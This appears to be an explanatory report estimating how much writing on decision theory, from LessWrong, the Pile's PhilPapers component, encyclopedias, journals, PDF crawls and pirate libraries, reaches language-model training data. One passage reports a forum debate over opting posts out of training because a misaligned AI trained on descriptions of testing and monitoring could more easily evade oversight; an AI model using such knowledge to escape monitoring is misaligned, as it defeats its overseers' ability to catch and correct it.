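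These 590 posts seem to be longer than is typical for the site and to have more comments, though the simplest estimate assumes they are typical in both respects. About 500 of the entries in LessWrong's *Decision theory*, the page for the general tag, total roughly 13,600 comments and 3,700 minutes of reading. They average 27 comments per post, against 19.7 for the whole site. At an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, the average post would have about 1,850 words, 40% more than the site's average. The table compares the estimates, all of which assume that comments have the site's average length of 106 words.

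| Assumption | Posts | Words, with comments | Tokens at 1.3 per word | Tokens at 1.79 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the site | 590 | 2.0 million | 2.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Length and comments from the tag page | 590 | 2.8 million | 3.6 million | 5.0 million |
| The same, with no overlap between tags | 823 | 3.9 million | 5.1 million | 7.0 million |

The middle row gives the best of the three estimates, about 4 or 5 million tokens of decision-theory text on LessWrong. The tags introduce errors in both directions. The 590 posts include one on how a user lost 100 pounds, one on applying the mathematics of job searches to dating, and several long appendices of mathematical proofs. The count leaves out arguments about Newcomb's problem in the comments on posts about other subjects, as well as posts that have only a related tag, such as "Acausal Trade" (85 posts), which covers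 deals between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other.

A narrower count would include only posts with at least one of the four tags for Newcomb's problem and the theories developed on the forum. There are between 84 and 233 such posts, depending on how much the tags overlap. At the lengths in the middle row, that is 0.5 million to 2 million tokens. Much of the rest is about expected utility, bargaining, the prisoner's dilemma and the meaning of "could" in statements about choice.

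None of these figures measures how much text supports functional or updateless decision theory. The philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on the forum in 2019, and it received 57 comments. A 2021 defence of the theory by the user Heighn received 221. The tag page also lists introductions to causal and evidential decision theory, and a post by a two-boxer. Training on all of this material would expose a model to the academic theories often, though usually in the words of people who reject causal decision theory.

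### Counting the Alignment Forum only once

The Alignment Forum publishes technical research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It shares a database with LessWrong, and its posts also appear there. LessWrong shows all comments, while the Alignment Forum shows only comments that its members wrote or promoted. The May crawl of LessWrong should therefore contain nearly all of the Alignment Forum's public text, and adding the Alignment Forum's posts to the estimate would count them twice.

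A training corpus can contain both the LessWrong and the Alignment Forum versions of a post. Software that removes only exact copies could easily keep both, because the comments beneath the post differ. The two web addresses also differ, but they include the same identifying code, so someone measuring how much writing is available should count each code once. Someone measuring a finished corpus should count both copies if both remain, since the model trains on both. GreaterWrong and other mirrors create the same problem.

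Technical research on decision theory is more likely than newcomers' writing to appear on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Researchers such as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who worked on the subject at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have published many of their technical posts on both sites. A newcomer's attempt to solve Newcomb's problem normally appears only on LessWrong, as do most of the replies to it.

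### Do models train on it?

No public record shows how much LessWrong text is in the closed models' training data, so the evidence is indirect. Several people have packaged the site's text as datasets. Harley-ml recommends its copy for both pretraining and fine-tuning language models. Nous Research, a group that works on open models, has released another. The May 2026 crawl is meant mainly for research on online discussion, and its page listed 69 downloads for the previous month.

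These datasets make the text easy to obtain, but their existence does not prove that any large developer used them. Their legal status is also somewhat uncertain. The Harley-ml copy has a permissive licence, but the publisher of the May crawl could find no licence for the forum's text. The site's terms, as one user quoted them, leave the rights with the people who wrote the posts. A cautious developer might avoid the packaged copies and still train on the same pages through Common Crawl.

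Users have also run informal tests. One user reports that models can write a list of comments on a post in which prominent commenters appear with their usual styles and topics. Another reports that Claude, without searching the web, knows details of specific things the user wrote on LessWrong, and this user is fairly confident that the posts themselves were in the training data. But another comment in the same discussion pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on text from LessWrong or only on text about it.

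That objection is strong against the imitation test, because the best-known commenters have readers well beyond the forum. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with 10,952 comments in the May crawl, also has a widely read website, and a model could have learned his style there. The objection is weaker against the recall of details, provided that nobody else had discussed them. But the person who wrote the post is judging the model's answer, and could mistake a good guess from the title for recall.

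A stricter test would check for exact wording by giving the model the first half of old comments that no search engine finds anywhere else and comparing its continuations with the originals. Comments written after the model's training data ended would serve as controls, because the model could match those only by guessing. If it completed many of the old comments word for word and none of the new ones, text about LessWrong could not explain the result, though the words might have come from the original page, a mirror or a dataset. A failure would be much weaker evidence that the comments were absent from the training data, since models rarely reproduce passages that appear there only once or twice.

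Anyone can search an open corpus for a distinctive sentence from a comment to see whether the corpus includes that comment's page, so none of this is necessary there.

The models' answers to decision problems are weaker evidence. LessWrong's tag page includes a March 2026 post by Olivia Scharfman, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*. (A thirder answers "one third" to Sleeping Beauty, a separate probability puzzle.) Functional decision theory recommends both taking one box and smoking, while causal and evidential decision theory each recommend only one of these. But someone who had never heard of these theories might also take one box because one-boxers get rich, and smoke because smoking does no harm in the story. The pattern is therefore compatible with heavy training on LessWrong but could arise without it.

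### Crawlers and the dispute among users

LessWrong has generally been open to crawlers. Around 2024, a user checked the robots.txt files of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and several research organisations, and found that none of them excluded the crawlers that collect text for language models. This is better evidence that the forum is in training data than models' imitation of its commenters, because it means that LessWrong's robots.txt did not exclude Common Crawl.

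LessWrong has since become easier for software to read. It publishes instructions for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. An agent can request posts, comments, tags and whole sequences of posts in Markdown, a plain-text format. One option omits heavy media, mathematics and tables, and so would remove much of a formal post on decision theory. The instructions suggest that the site's managers want machines to read it, but they cover reading and editing, not training, so they do not give permission to train on the text.

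Some people write online partly to reach future models. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that much of the value of recent writing comes from getting it into language models, and that people who stay silent erase their facts, values and preferences from the future. Gwern acknowledges that publishing carries a risk, because models and other tools can identify an anonymous author from style alone. On LessWrong, a user who wanted to reach as many AI systems as possible called the forum an obvious place for developers to scrape, and asked where to put writing that did not belong there. Commenters recommended public code repositories and Hugging Face datasets. Others hope the forum's text will make models reason better, or think that models familiar with AI safety research could help with it.

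Other users want to keep some posts out of training data. One asked LessWrong to let authors opt out, arguing that a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) would be harder to catch if it had been trained on descriptions of how people test and monitor models. Much of that material is on LessWrong. The user proposed adding an instruction to robots.txt, requiring logged-out readers to pass a human-verification test, or inserting a canary string. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to find and discard documents containing it.

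Critics replied that AI companies largely ignore robots.txt and canaries, and that an unreliable opt-out could tempt people to publish things they would otherwise keep private. Their doubts have some support. According to a discussion on the forum, Claude and a base version of GPT-4 had both learned the canary string of BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models, so at least some documents containing it must have got past any filters. The user who proposed the opt-out thought that many companies try to filter out canaries but sometimes fail, and that keeping the posts from even one leading developer would be worthwhile.

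They also disagreed about whether exclusion matters when models can search the web, since a model could read the post while working. The reply was that testers can study a model without internet access, and that a model that looks something up is more likely to leave traces of it in its written reasoning. Someone else suggested that anyone with a real secret should use a private messaging service, which would also keep out human readers. Supporters of exclusion answered that they only wanted to make models less likely to train on the text, not to keep it secret.

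An opt-out would probably have little effect on how much decision theory is in training data. The posts that worry people are mostly about monitoring AI systems and evading that monitoring. Some decision-theory posts might qualify for an opt-out, such as those on blackmail between AI systems, but an introduction to Newcomb's problem would not. An opt-out would also come too late for older posts, which are already in archived crawls, so even a full block on the site tomorrow would mainly reduce the share of new posts.

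### Why a small site may contribute so much

The first reason is length. The average post tagged "decision theory" has about 6,100 to 8,400 tokens, including comments. That is closer to the 9,600 tokens of an average science PDF in Olmo 3's training data than to the 840 of a web page. Together, the 590 discussions have as many tokens as about 380 to 520 such PDFs.

Comments account for much of that. A 2009 post called *Counterfactual Mugging* takes two minutes to read and has 299 comments. It describes a predictor who tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have paid you far more, provided it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. At the site's average comment length, the comments would total about 32,000 words, more than sixty times the length of the post. Yudkowsky's 2008 post on Newcomb's problem has 620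 comments, or about 66,000 words by the same estimate. Of the roughly 500 posts totaled above, the ten with the most comments have a quarter of all the comments.

Nine of those ten threads began before 2014, so people who build datasets from many crawls have had many chances to collect them. The threads required no payment or login, so the crawler could access them.

Decision theory is also far more concentrated on LessWrong than on the web as a whole. If it made up one in every million tokens of the web text in Olmo 3's final mix, the mix would contain 4.5 million tokens on the subject. LessWrong alone could supply about that many if every post and comment were included once.

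Many of the comments on LessWrong's decision-theory posts may be missing from training data. Some dataset builders discard very long pages, and a page with 620 comments would have around 100,000 tokens. Others lose the comments when they extract the text from a page. Without comments, LessWrong would have between 1.4 million and 2 million tokens of decision-theory text.

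## Open-access philosophy: the PhilPapers part of the Pile

LessWrong's text probably reaches most models because general web crawlers collect it. Academic philosophy has also reached some models because dataset builders deliberately included it. In 2020 the research group EleutherAI released the Pile, an 825 GiB (about 886 GB) collection of mostly English text. One of its 22 components consists of papers from PhilPapers, the index of philosophical research that also runs the surveys of philosophers. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) write in *The Pile* that they chose PhilPapers for its "abstract, conceptual discourse" and high-quality academic writing.

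They put the component at 2.38 GiB, with an average document of 73.37 KiB. The mixture uses each document twice, which makes philosophy papers 0.38% of the whole. The number of papers and tokens follows from these figures and from the ratio of tokens to bytes that they measured for this component with GPT-2's tokenizer:

**Papers: 2.38 GiB ÷ 73.37 KiB = about 34,000**

**Tokens: 2.38 GiB × 0.2688 tokens per byte = about 687 million**

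The average paper therefore has about 20,200 tokens, roughly twice as many as the average science PDF in Olmo 3's pool. One pass through the Pile includes about 1.4 billion tokens of philosophy papers, because each paper appears twice. Without the repetition, the component still has about two and a half times as many tokens as all the posts and comments in the May 2026 crawl of LessWrong, counted with the same tokenizer.

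### How the papers were gathered

According to the UPEI Library website, PhilPapers combines an index of publications, an aggregator that finds open papers on other websites, and an archive that stores papers itself. The index is by far the largest, with 2,856,030 books and articles according to PhilPapers. For most of these it has only a title, the publication details and sometimes an abstract. In September 2022, when the index had 2,594,957 works, PhilPapers counted 345,257 open-access preprints across the aggregator and the archive, equivalent to 13% of the index. The archive, PhilArchive, has about 75,250 records, according to its entry in SPI-Hub's directory of preprint servers.

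EleutherAI collected its records through OAI-PMH, a protocol that lets software download an archive's catalogue in bulk. The UPEI description links this protocol to the archive, so the Pile's papers probably came mainly from the archive rather than the wider aggregator. EleutherAI skipped records that were invalid, that authors had removed, or that had no working link to a PDF. It extracted the text of each PDF, ignoring scans without machine-readable text, and discarded anything shorter than 1,000 characters. It kept non-English papers, which made up about 30% of the component. The papers in the final component equalled about 1.3% of the works that PhilPapers indexed in 2022.

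Gao and colleagues also tested how well models trained on different corpora predict philosophy papers outside their training data. They trained identical 1.3-billion-parameter models on samples of about 40 GB each and measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. The model trained on the Pile needed 1.13 bits per byte for the PhilPapers text, compared with 1.21 for a model trained on unfiltered English pages from Common Crawl and 1.43 for one trained on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl.

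This suggests that the ordinary web of 2020 was a poor substitute for philosophy papers, and that filtering made it a worse one. Gao and colleagues suspect CC-100's filter, which removes pages that are too similar to Wikipedia or too different from it. But language may explain part of the gap. The two comparison samples were in English, so the models trained on them had little chance to learn the languages of the 30% of papers that weren't.

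### How much of it is decision theory

The Pile does not label its philosophy papers by subject, but PhilPapers sorts many of the works in its index into topics. PhilPapers lists 4,423 works under decision theory and 131 under Newcomb's problem. The Newcomb's problem list also appears on PhilArchive. Both lists include works without a download link, so they seem to cover the whole index and not only the open papers.

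The share is these counts divided by the number of works that PhilPapers could have sorted, which is uncertain. Dividing by the full index gives 0.15%, which is too low because most works in the index have no assigned topic. PhilPapers describes its sorted bibliography as having half a million entries, which gives 0.88%. Hugging Face's *philpapers 260508*, a May 2026 crawl of PhilPapers' category pages, contains 1,128,673 different works, which gives 0.39%.

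The philosopher Brian Weatherson measured the subject's share differently, using software to sort the articles that twelve philosophy journals published between 1876 and 2013 into topics by vocabulary. His page on this topic, *2.57 Decision Theory*, assigns it 235 articles, or 0.7% of the total. The topic's most characteristic words include "utility", "expected" and "box", but also "Mill" and "utilitarianism", so some of these articles must be about ethics.

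The table applies each share to the Pile's 34,000 papers.

| Basis for the share | Share | Papers | Tokens | Tokens with each paper used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers' full index | 0.15% | 53 | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Works on PhilPapers' category pages | 0.39% | 133 | 2.7 million | 5.4 million |
| Twelve journals | 0.7% | 238 | 4.8 million | 9.6 million |
| PhilPapers' sorted bibliography | 0.88% | 301 | 6.1 million | 12.2 million |

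The last three rows are more credible. They suggest the component had roughly 3 million to 6 million tokens of decision theory before repetition, about as much as LessWrong has today.

All four rows are based on the assumption that the papers EleutherAI collected were spread across subjects in the same way as the literature in general. This may not be true, since 30% of the Pile's papers are in languages other than English, compared with about 13% of the works in the May 2026 crawl. If all the decision-theory papers were in English, the estimate in the second row would fall from 133 papers to about 108.

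By contrast, PhilSci Archive, an open archive for papers in the philosophy of science, files 365 of its 7,607 "General Issues" items under decision theory. That is 4.8%, many times the share in PhilPapers. Some of the difference must arise because probability and rational belief are central topics in the philosophy of science. But philosophers who write about decision theory may also be unusually willing to post their papers, in which case the estimates in the table are too low.

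The label also covers far more than the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. PhilSci Archive's list of decision-theory items includes papers on peer review, voting, and probability in quantum mechanics. Of the roughly 200 titles by authors with surnames from A to K, only eight (about 4%) mention Newcomb's problem or causal decision theory, and another eight mention Sleeping Beauty. Similarly, the Newcomb list on PhilPapers is 3% as long as its decision-theory list.

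The method used in the second and fourth rows gives an estimate of only four to nine papers classified under Newcomb's problem in the Pile's philosophy component, or about 80,000 to 180,000 tokens. The true number is probably higher, because the Newcomb category has no editor and many papers discuss the problem without being mainly about it. By comparison, LessWrong's 84 posts tagged "Newcomb's Problem" have at least 500,000 tokens, including comments. The academic papers also focus on a different dispute, the one between causal and evidential decision theory. Many of the first 37 titles in the Newcomb category defend or attack these theories, and none mentions functional or updateless decision theory.

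### The balance within the Pile

For decision theory as a whole, the Pile probably contained more academic writing than writing from LessWrong, because its builders deliberately included academic sources. LessWrong had no component of its own, but its pages could get in through Pile-CC, the builders' selection from Common Crawl. Pile-CC used only 22 randomly chosen chunks out of 3,679 from the 2013 to 2020 crawls, or 0.6%, and a quality filter then kept about 24% of the text in that sample.

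They could also get in through OpenWebText2, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The Pile includes this component twice. If academic papers account for 5.4 million tokens, as in the second row, OpenWebText2 would have to contain more than half of all the decision-theory text on LessWrong today to match them. That is unlikely, since OpenWebText2 stops in April 2020 and excludes every link with a combined score below three.

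The Pile's academic total also includes some rationalist work. The arXiv component has 1,264,405 papers from before August 2020, so it should include *Functional Decision Theory* and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, unless their source files failed to convert. Books3, a component taken from a pirate library, could also have added academic books on decision theory.

Gao and colleagues removed duplicates only within OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC, because comparing the whole Pile would have taken too much memory. A philosopher's preprint could therefore appear twice through PhilPapers, twice more through arXiv, and again as a web page.

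### The Stanford Encyclopedia and Wikipedia

Scholarly encyclopedias are a smaller source of decision theory, but crawlers can reach them more easily than most journals. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* is free to read without a login. A copy from August 2025 has about 33 million tokens in 1,600 articles. The average article has 20,600 tokens, nearly the same as the average paper in the Pile.

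Judging by their titles, six of its entries are mainly about decision theory: "Decision Theory", "Causal Decision Theory", "Descriptive Decision Theory", "Dynamic Choice", and two entries on normative theories of rational choice, one about expected utility and the other about its rivals. If they are of average length, these six total about 124,000 tokens. Adding "Game Theory", "Prisoner's Dilemma", "Pascal's Wager" and "The St. Petersburg Paradox" would bring the total to about 206,000.

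Six entries are 0.38% of the encyclopedia and ten are 0.63%, which is within the range of the more credible estimates for PhilPapers. But LessWrong's posts and comments on decision theory contain about 30 times as many tokens as the six entries.

Wikipedia's coverage is also small, though builders of training sets often repeat its articles. Wikipedia has separate articles on decision theory, Newcomb's paradox, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, and others on related puzzles such as the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes. If there are 50 relevant articles averaging 3,000 tokens each (both numbers are guesses), they contain 150,000 tokens in total. The average Wikipedia article in the Pile has about 270 tokens, but articles on well-known theories tend to be much longer.

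The Pile uses Wikipedia three times, more often than any other component, so those 150,000 tokens would become 450,000. That is still less than a tenth of the middle estimates for the PhilPapers papers. The Wikipedia text counts as lay writing, but a model would learn much the same arguments from it as from the encyclopedia entries.

### Philosophy in later collections

The Pile is now mainly of historical interest. EleutherAI trained its GPT-Neo models on it, and researchers used it for years to compare different kinds of model. Copyright complaints later led to takedowns of the dataset, and current models train on much larger collections.

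Later training datasets have generally drawn their research papers from collections that cover all fields. A common source is peS2o, which contains text from open-access research PDFs and derives from a larger collection called S2ORC. The version that Elazar and colleagues studied has about 8.2 million papers, so it would match the Pile's number of philosophy papers if only about 0.4% of its papers were philosophy.

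Philosophy's share of peS2o is uncertain but unlikely to be large. Even in the Pile, whose builders sought out philosophy, it supplied only 1.6% of the text from full research papers. The rest came from arXiv and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. A general collection like peS2o will also include decision theory from economics and statistics, which the estimates based on PhilPapers mostly miss. Much of that work is about applying expected utility and never mentions Newcomb's problem.

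In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released a successor to the Pile with much stricter licensing rules. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under an open licence. They count a licence as open only if it lets anyone use, modify and share the work for any purpose. This definition includes the Creative Commons licences CC BY, which requires only attribution, and CC BY-SA, which also requires adaptations to have the same licence. It excludes licences that forbid commercial use or modified versions.

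### Free to read and free to reuse

Anyone can read an open-access paper, but they may not have the right to copy it into a dataset and distribute it. When a philosopher uploads a preprint to PhilArchive, the copyright stays with the philosopher or the publisher. The Pile's builders considered whether authors had consented to having their work copied and distributed this way, but did not require consent. The Common Pile's builders required an open licence, which limited the philosophy they could include.

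The Common Pile has no PhilPapers component. Its research papers come from peS2o, PubMed Central and arXiv, and it includes only those whose full text is openly licensed. Some free-to-read philosophy journals, such as *Ergo* and *Philosophers' Imprint*, have generally published under licences that forbid commercial use, which don't count as open. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* is also free to read but not openly licensed. Wikipedia's articles are under CC BY-SA, so the Common Pile can include all of them.

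The Common Pile includes the abstracts of arXiv papers even when the papers themselves have no open licence, because arXiv releases all its abstracts for unrestricted use. The abstract of *Functional Decision Theory* should therefore be in the collection whatever the paper's licence. An abstract names the theory and states its main conclusions in a couple of hundred words, but leaves out nearly all of the argument.

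Web pages had to pass an additional check. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with an open Creative Commons notice. Many of these notices covered only a picture on the page, so the team checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those whose entire content had such a licence. This would exclude a philosopher's small blog even if every post were under CC BY. LessWrong would instead be excluded because its writers keep the rights to their posts.

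A collection built this way would lean towards lay writing on decision theory. It would have all of Wikipedia's articles on the subject, a small part of the academic literature and very little from rationalist forums. The arguments for functional decision theory would mostly be missing, apart from those in Wikipedia and a few preprints.

Few developers limit themselves to such text. Kandpal and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile, and they performed about as well as Meta's first Llama model of the same size. But EleutherAI acknowledges in its announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*, that smaller test models trained on the Common Pile did worse than those trained on FineWeb, a large corpus of filtered web pages. It attributes the gap to FineWeb's much larger pool of text, which lets its builders be more selective.

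FineWeb's licence is also open, but it covers only the collection as a whole, not the documents in it. A corpus can therefore be openly licensed and still contain a *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry whose author never gave permission for reuse.

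## Journals and books behind paywalls

Some academic work on decision theory is behind paywalls. Nozick's 1969 essay on Newcomb's problem appeared in a volume honouring the philosopher Carl Hempel, which Springer still sells by the chapter, and much of the later debate took place in subscription journals. A web crawler can collect these works only if free copies are online. Otherwise the developer has to buy the text, license it or take it from a pirate library.

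### The journals and their terms

Most journals that publish decision theory are hybrid. They make a paper free if the author's university or funder pays, and put the rest behind a paywall. In January 2023, Crüwell, Lisciandra and Teira contacted the editors of 27 journals relevant to the philosophy of science and found that 25 were hybrid (*The Prospects of For-Profit Open Access in Philosophy of Science Journals*). The table includes five of those 27, along with other philosophy journals that have published decision theory.

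| Journals | Publisher | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, *Philosophical Studies*, *Theory and Decision* | Springer | Hybrid |
| *Philosophy of Science*, *Economics & Philosophy* | Cambridge University Press | Hybrid |
| *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* | University of Chicago Press | Hybrid |
| *Mind*, *Analysis* | Oxford University Press | Hybrid |
| *Noûs*, *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* | Wiley | Hybrid |
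| *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* | Taylor & Francis | Hybrid |
| *Philosophical Review* | Duke University Press | Subscription |
| *Journal of Philosophy* | Journal of Philosophy, Inc. | Subscription |
| *Ergo*, *Philosophers' Imprint* | University of Michigan | Free to read |

Some editors have left commercial publishers. *Thought*, formerly a Wiley journal, moved to a new publisher and became open access with its eleventh volume, according to Leiter Reports' *Thought* (2022). The editors of the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* left Springer Nature to start a free journal, as the Open Library of Humanities announced in *Flagship Springer Nature journal flips to diamond open access at the OLH*. Such moves generally make only new papers free to read, so they do little to open access to arguments published in the 1970s and 1980s.

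### How much a crawler cannot reach

The best available figure for open access in philosophy comes from ethics, as nobody seems to publish a current rate for philosophy alone. Ethicists at 41 leading philosophy departments published 1,682 journal articles between 2010 and 2015, and a few years later 56% of them could be found free through Google Scholar. 14% were free on the publisher's own site. The other free copies were on academic networks such as Academia.edu, in archives such as PhilPapers, or on personal and university pages.

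That sample includes medical and scientific articles, which are more often free to read, so the rate for philosophy was probably lower. Automated counts are much lower, at 35% for philosophy and theology articles from 2011 to 2013 and 11% for philosophy articles from 2015. The 11% figure covers only journals in one selective index, and software finds fewer free copies than a person searching by hand.

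Recent papers are more often free. In four of the journals that Crüwell and colleagues examined, including *Synthese* and *Erkenntnis*, the combined share of papers free from the publisher rose from 22% in 2020 to 46% in 2022. They call their figures a rough proxy because the database they used seems to have changed its definition of open access between years. Broader counts are similar. *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures*, from the publishers' association STM, gives 45% for social science and humanities articles in 2025, and *Snapshot 2024* (2025) gives 41% for the two fields combined, with books included. *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024) gives a higher figure, more than half of humanities articles by 2020. A new philosophy paper is therefore about as likely to be free as not.

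These rates allow a rough estimate of how much writing on decision theory is behind paywalls. PhilPapers lists 4,423 works on the subject. The average science PDF in Olmo 3 has about 9,600 tokens, and the average philosophy paper in the Pile has about 20,200.

**4,423 × 9,600 to 20,200 = 42 million to 89 million tokens**

| Assumed free share | Free to read | Behind a paywall |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5–10 million | 38–80 million |
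| 35% | 15–31 million | 28–58 million |
| 56% | 24–50 million | 19–39 million |

Even the lowest estimate of the free literature roughly equals the 4 or 5 million tokens of decision theory on LessWrong. The total is uncertain because PhilPapers hasn't assigned a topic to most of its index and the list includes books, which are far longer than papers. The 56% rate is probably too high for older works. Software may also be unable to access a copy that a person can read, since Academia.edu often requires a login to download.

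### Two papers

David Lewis's "Causal Decision Theory" is a classic defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It appeared in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 1981, and Taylor & Francis charges non-subscribers to read it. Oxford University Press reprinted it in the second volume of Lewis's *Philosophical Papers*, which is also for sale. Readers have posted scans online, but a crawler would have to find one to collect the text.

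"Cheating Death in Damascus", by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. It defends functional decision theory using a puzzle about a man fleeing Death, who has already predicted which city the man will choose. The journal charges for access, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, has a free preprint on its website.

Both papers are academic writing, but the one by a rationalist author is much easier to collect. Two papers can't establish a pattern, but this one would not be surprising, since rationalist researchers want people outside universities to read their work and nobody posted preprints on the web in 1981. If the pattern holds, a crawler will find a larger share of the academic arguments for functional decision theory than of those for causal decision theory.

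### PDFs on authors' own pages

Most philosophers post their papers as PDFs, which the builders of older corpora mostly ignored. They used the HTML pages in Common Crawl, so a corpus could include a philosopher's list of publications but none of the papers on it. PDFs are only about 0.6% of the files in Common Crawl, according to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), and their text is hard to extract because a PDF records where to draw each character on the page but not which paragraph it belongs to.

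Common Crawl also truncated files at 1 MiB, about a million bytes, until it raised the limit to 5 MiB in March 2025. In one crawl from early 2023, this limit and other interruptions left 2% of HTML files and 25.6% of PDFs incomplete. A PDF normally keeps the index to its contents at the end of the file, so software often cannot open a truncated copy. A preprint like Levinstein and Soares's is usually below the limit, but a scan of Lewis's article contains 26 page images and could easily exceed it.

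To build FinePDFs, Hugging Face's team tried to download 303 million PDFs again from their original addresses because Common Crawl had apparently cut them short. They recovered 162 million files, of which 137 million were PDFs, and added them to the 1.3 billion PDFs that Common Crawl held complete. Links from older crawls were dead far more often than links from recent ones. This matters for philosophy because academics' personal pages tend to disappear when they retire or change universities.

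The team trained a small classifier to separate PDFs with usable embedded text from scans. Ordinary software extracted the embedded text, and a model that reads images transcribed the scans. FinePDFs can therefore include scans of old articles, unlike the Pile's philosophy component. After filtering and deduplication, the collection has 475 million documents in 1,733 languages and roughly 3 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025). That is an average of about 6,300 tokens per document.

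Hugging Face also offers a smaller edition, FinePDFs-Edu, with the top 10% of documents in each language by educational score. Under the scoring instructions, documents score higher if they are suitable for teaching from primary to grade school, and text with overly advanced concepts can't get the highest marks. A journal article on causal decision theory would probably score low, so a developer who trained on the smaller edition would lose much of the academic writing that made the full collection useful for this subject.

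For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI ran its own crawler, starting from academic sites and paper repositories, and collected 238 million different PDFs dating from before 2025. The crawler obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. Keeping only English documents with usable text and little spam left 160 million, and removing near-copies left 156 million. Software then discarded documents with sensitive personal information, such as bank statements, and those consisting largely of tables or numbers. About 101 million documents remained, with 972 billion tokens.

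These PDFs replaced peS2o. The new set has about twelve times as many documents as the version of peS2o that Elazar and colleagues examined, though many must be reports or manuals rather than research papers. The final training mix includes 805 billion tokens from the PDFs, or 13.6% of the total, and each token in the set is used 0.83 times on average.

Suppose the crawler found every free PDF on decision theory and the filters treated them like any others. If 56% of the literature is free, the mix would contain:

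**24 to 50 million tokens × 101/238 kept × 0.83 uses = 8 to 18 million tokens**

If the crawler found only half of the free papers, the result would be 4 to 9 million, still at least about as much as LessWrong could supply if all its decision-theory posts and comments appeared once. Some of the loss in the calculation comes from the English-only rule, so English philosophy papers may have survived at a higher rate.

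Anyone could check this estimate by searching Ai2's released data, *Dolma 3 Pool*, for "Newcomb" or a sentence from Lewis. The academic PDFs are in separate files by topic, so a researcher would need to download only the relevant ones. Nobody appears to have published such a search.

### Common Crawl and paywalled pages

In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had collected millions of paywalled news articles from publications including *The Economist*, the *New York Times* and *Harper's*. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes the explanation that many news sites send the full article to every visitor, then run code in the browser to hide the text from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it saves the full article.

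Reisner also accused Common Crawl of falsely claiming to comply with publishers' requests to remove their articles, according to the extract in beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*. Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' association, made a similar complaint to MediaPost.

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, denied the charges the same day. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, wrote that the crawler does not log in to websites, go behind paywalls or use any method designed to evade restrictions. He said that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking them, so it leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. His reply answers the charge of deception better than the charge about paywalls, because it does not address the browser code. A crawler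 can collect a paywalled article this way without logging in or trying to evade restrictions.

Journal sites are probably much less affected. Neither Reisner's published list nor Skrenta's reply mentions them, and their publishers' servers generally check whether a visitor has access before sending an article. A crawler without a subscription therefore receives a page with the abstract and perhaps the references. A 200-word abstract has about 260 tokens, or 1% to 3% of a paper. Looking up a few dozen articles from *Noûs* or *Synthese* in Common Crawl's index and reading the saved pages would show whether there are exceptions.

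A paywalled journal article can enter the archive in full if the crawler visits while the article is free. Publishers sometimes make articles free on their own sites without an open licence, either temporarily, to advertise an issue, or permanently after a delay. Such articles made up 16% of the free publications in the social science and humanities category of *Snapshot 2024*. The crawler's copy of a temporarily free article stays in the archive after the paywall returns.

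Skrenta was unconcerned about losing any single magazine and told Reisner, "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." This is partly true of Lewis's article, because the *Stanford Encyclopedia* and many LessWrong posts also explain causal decision theory.

### Pirate libraries

Books are harder to find free than articles. Most philosophy publishers have not started moving to open access for books, according to open-access.network's *Open Access in Philosophy*. It deals mainly with German-speaking countries, but the situation it describes is much like that in English-language publishing. Several central works of decision theory are books, including Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* and James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*.

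The Pile bypassed paywalls by including Books3, a set of 196,640 books from the pirate site Bibliotik. The average book has nearly 140,000 tokens, so around 30 to 35 books on decision theory would contain as much text as all of LessWrong's writing on the subject. It is unclear how many such books Books3 contained. Meta disclosed that it had trained its first Llama model on Books3, and the dataset's host took it down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

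Court records have since shown much larger downloads. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded Books3, at least five million copies of books from the pirate library LibGen, and at least two million from another called Pirate Library Mirror. If one in 200,000 of those seven million copies were a different book on decision theory, there would be 35 such books. Alsup found that Anthropic had selected various subsets of its library for training, so the fact that it had a book does not prove that a model learned from it.

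Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers about half a million works, and anyone can search the public list by title and author. Counting the decision-theory books on the list would give a minimum for the number Anthropic downloaded, because the list leaves out books whose US copyright was not registered in time.

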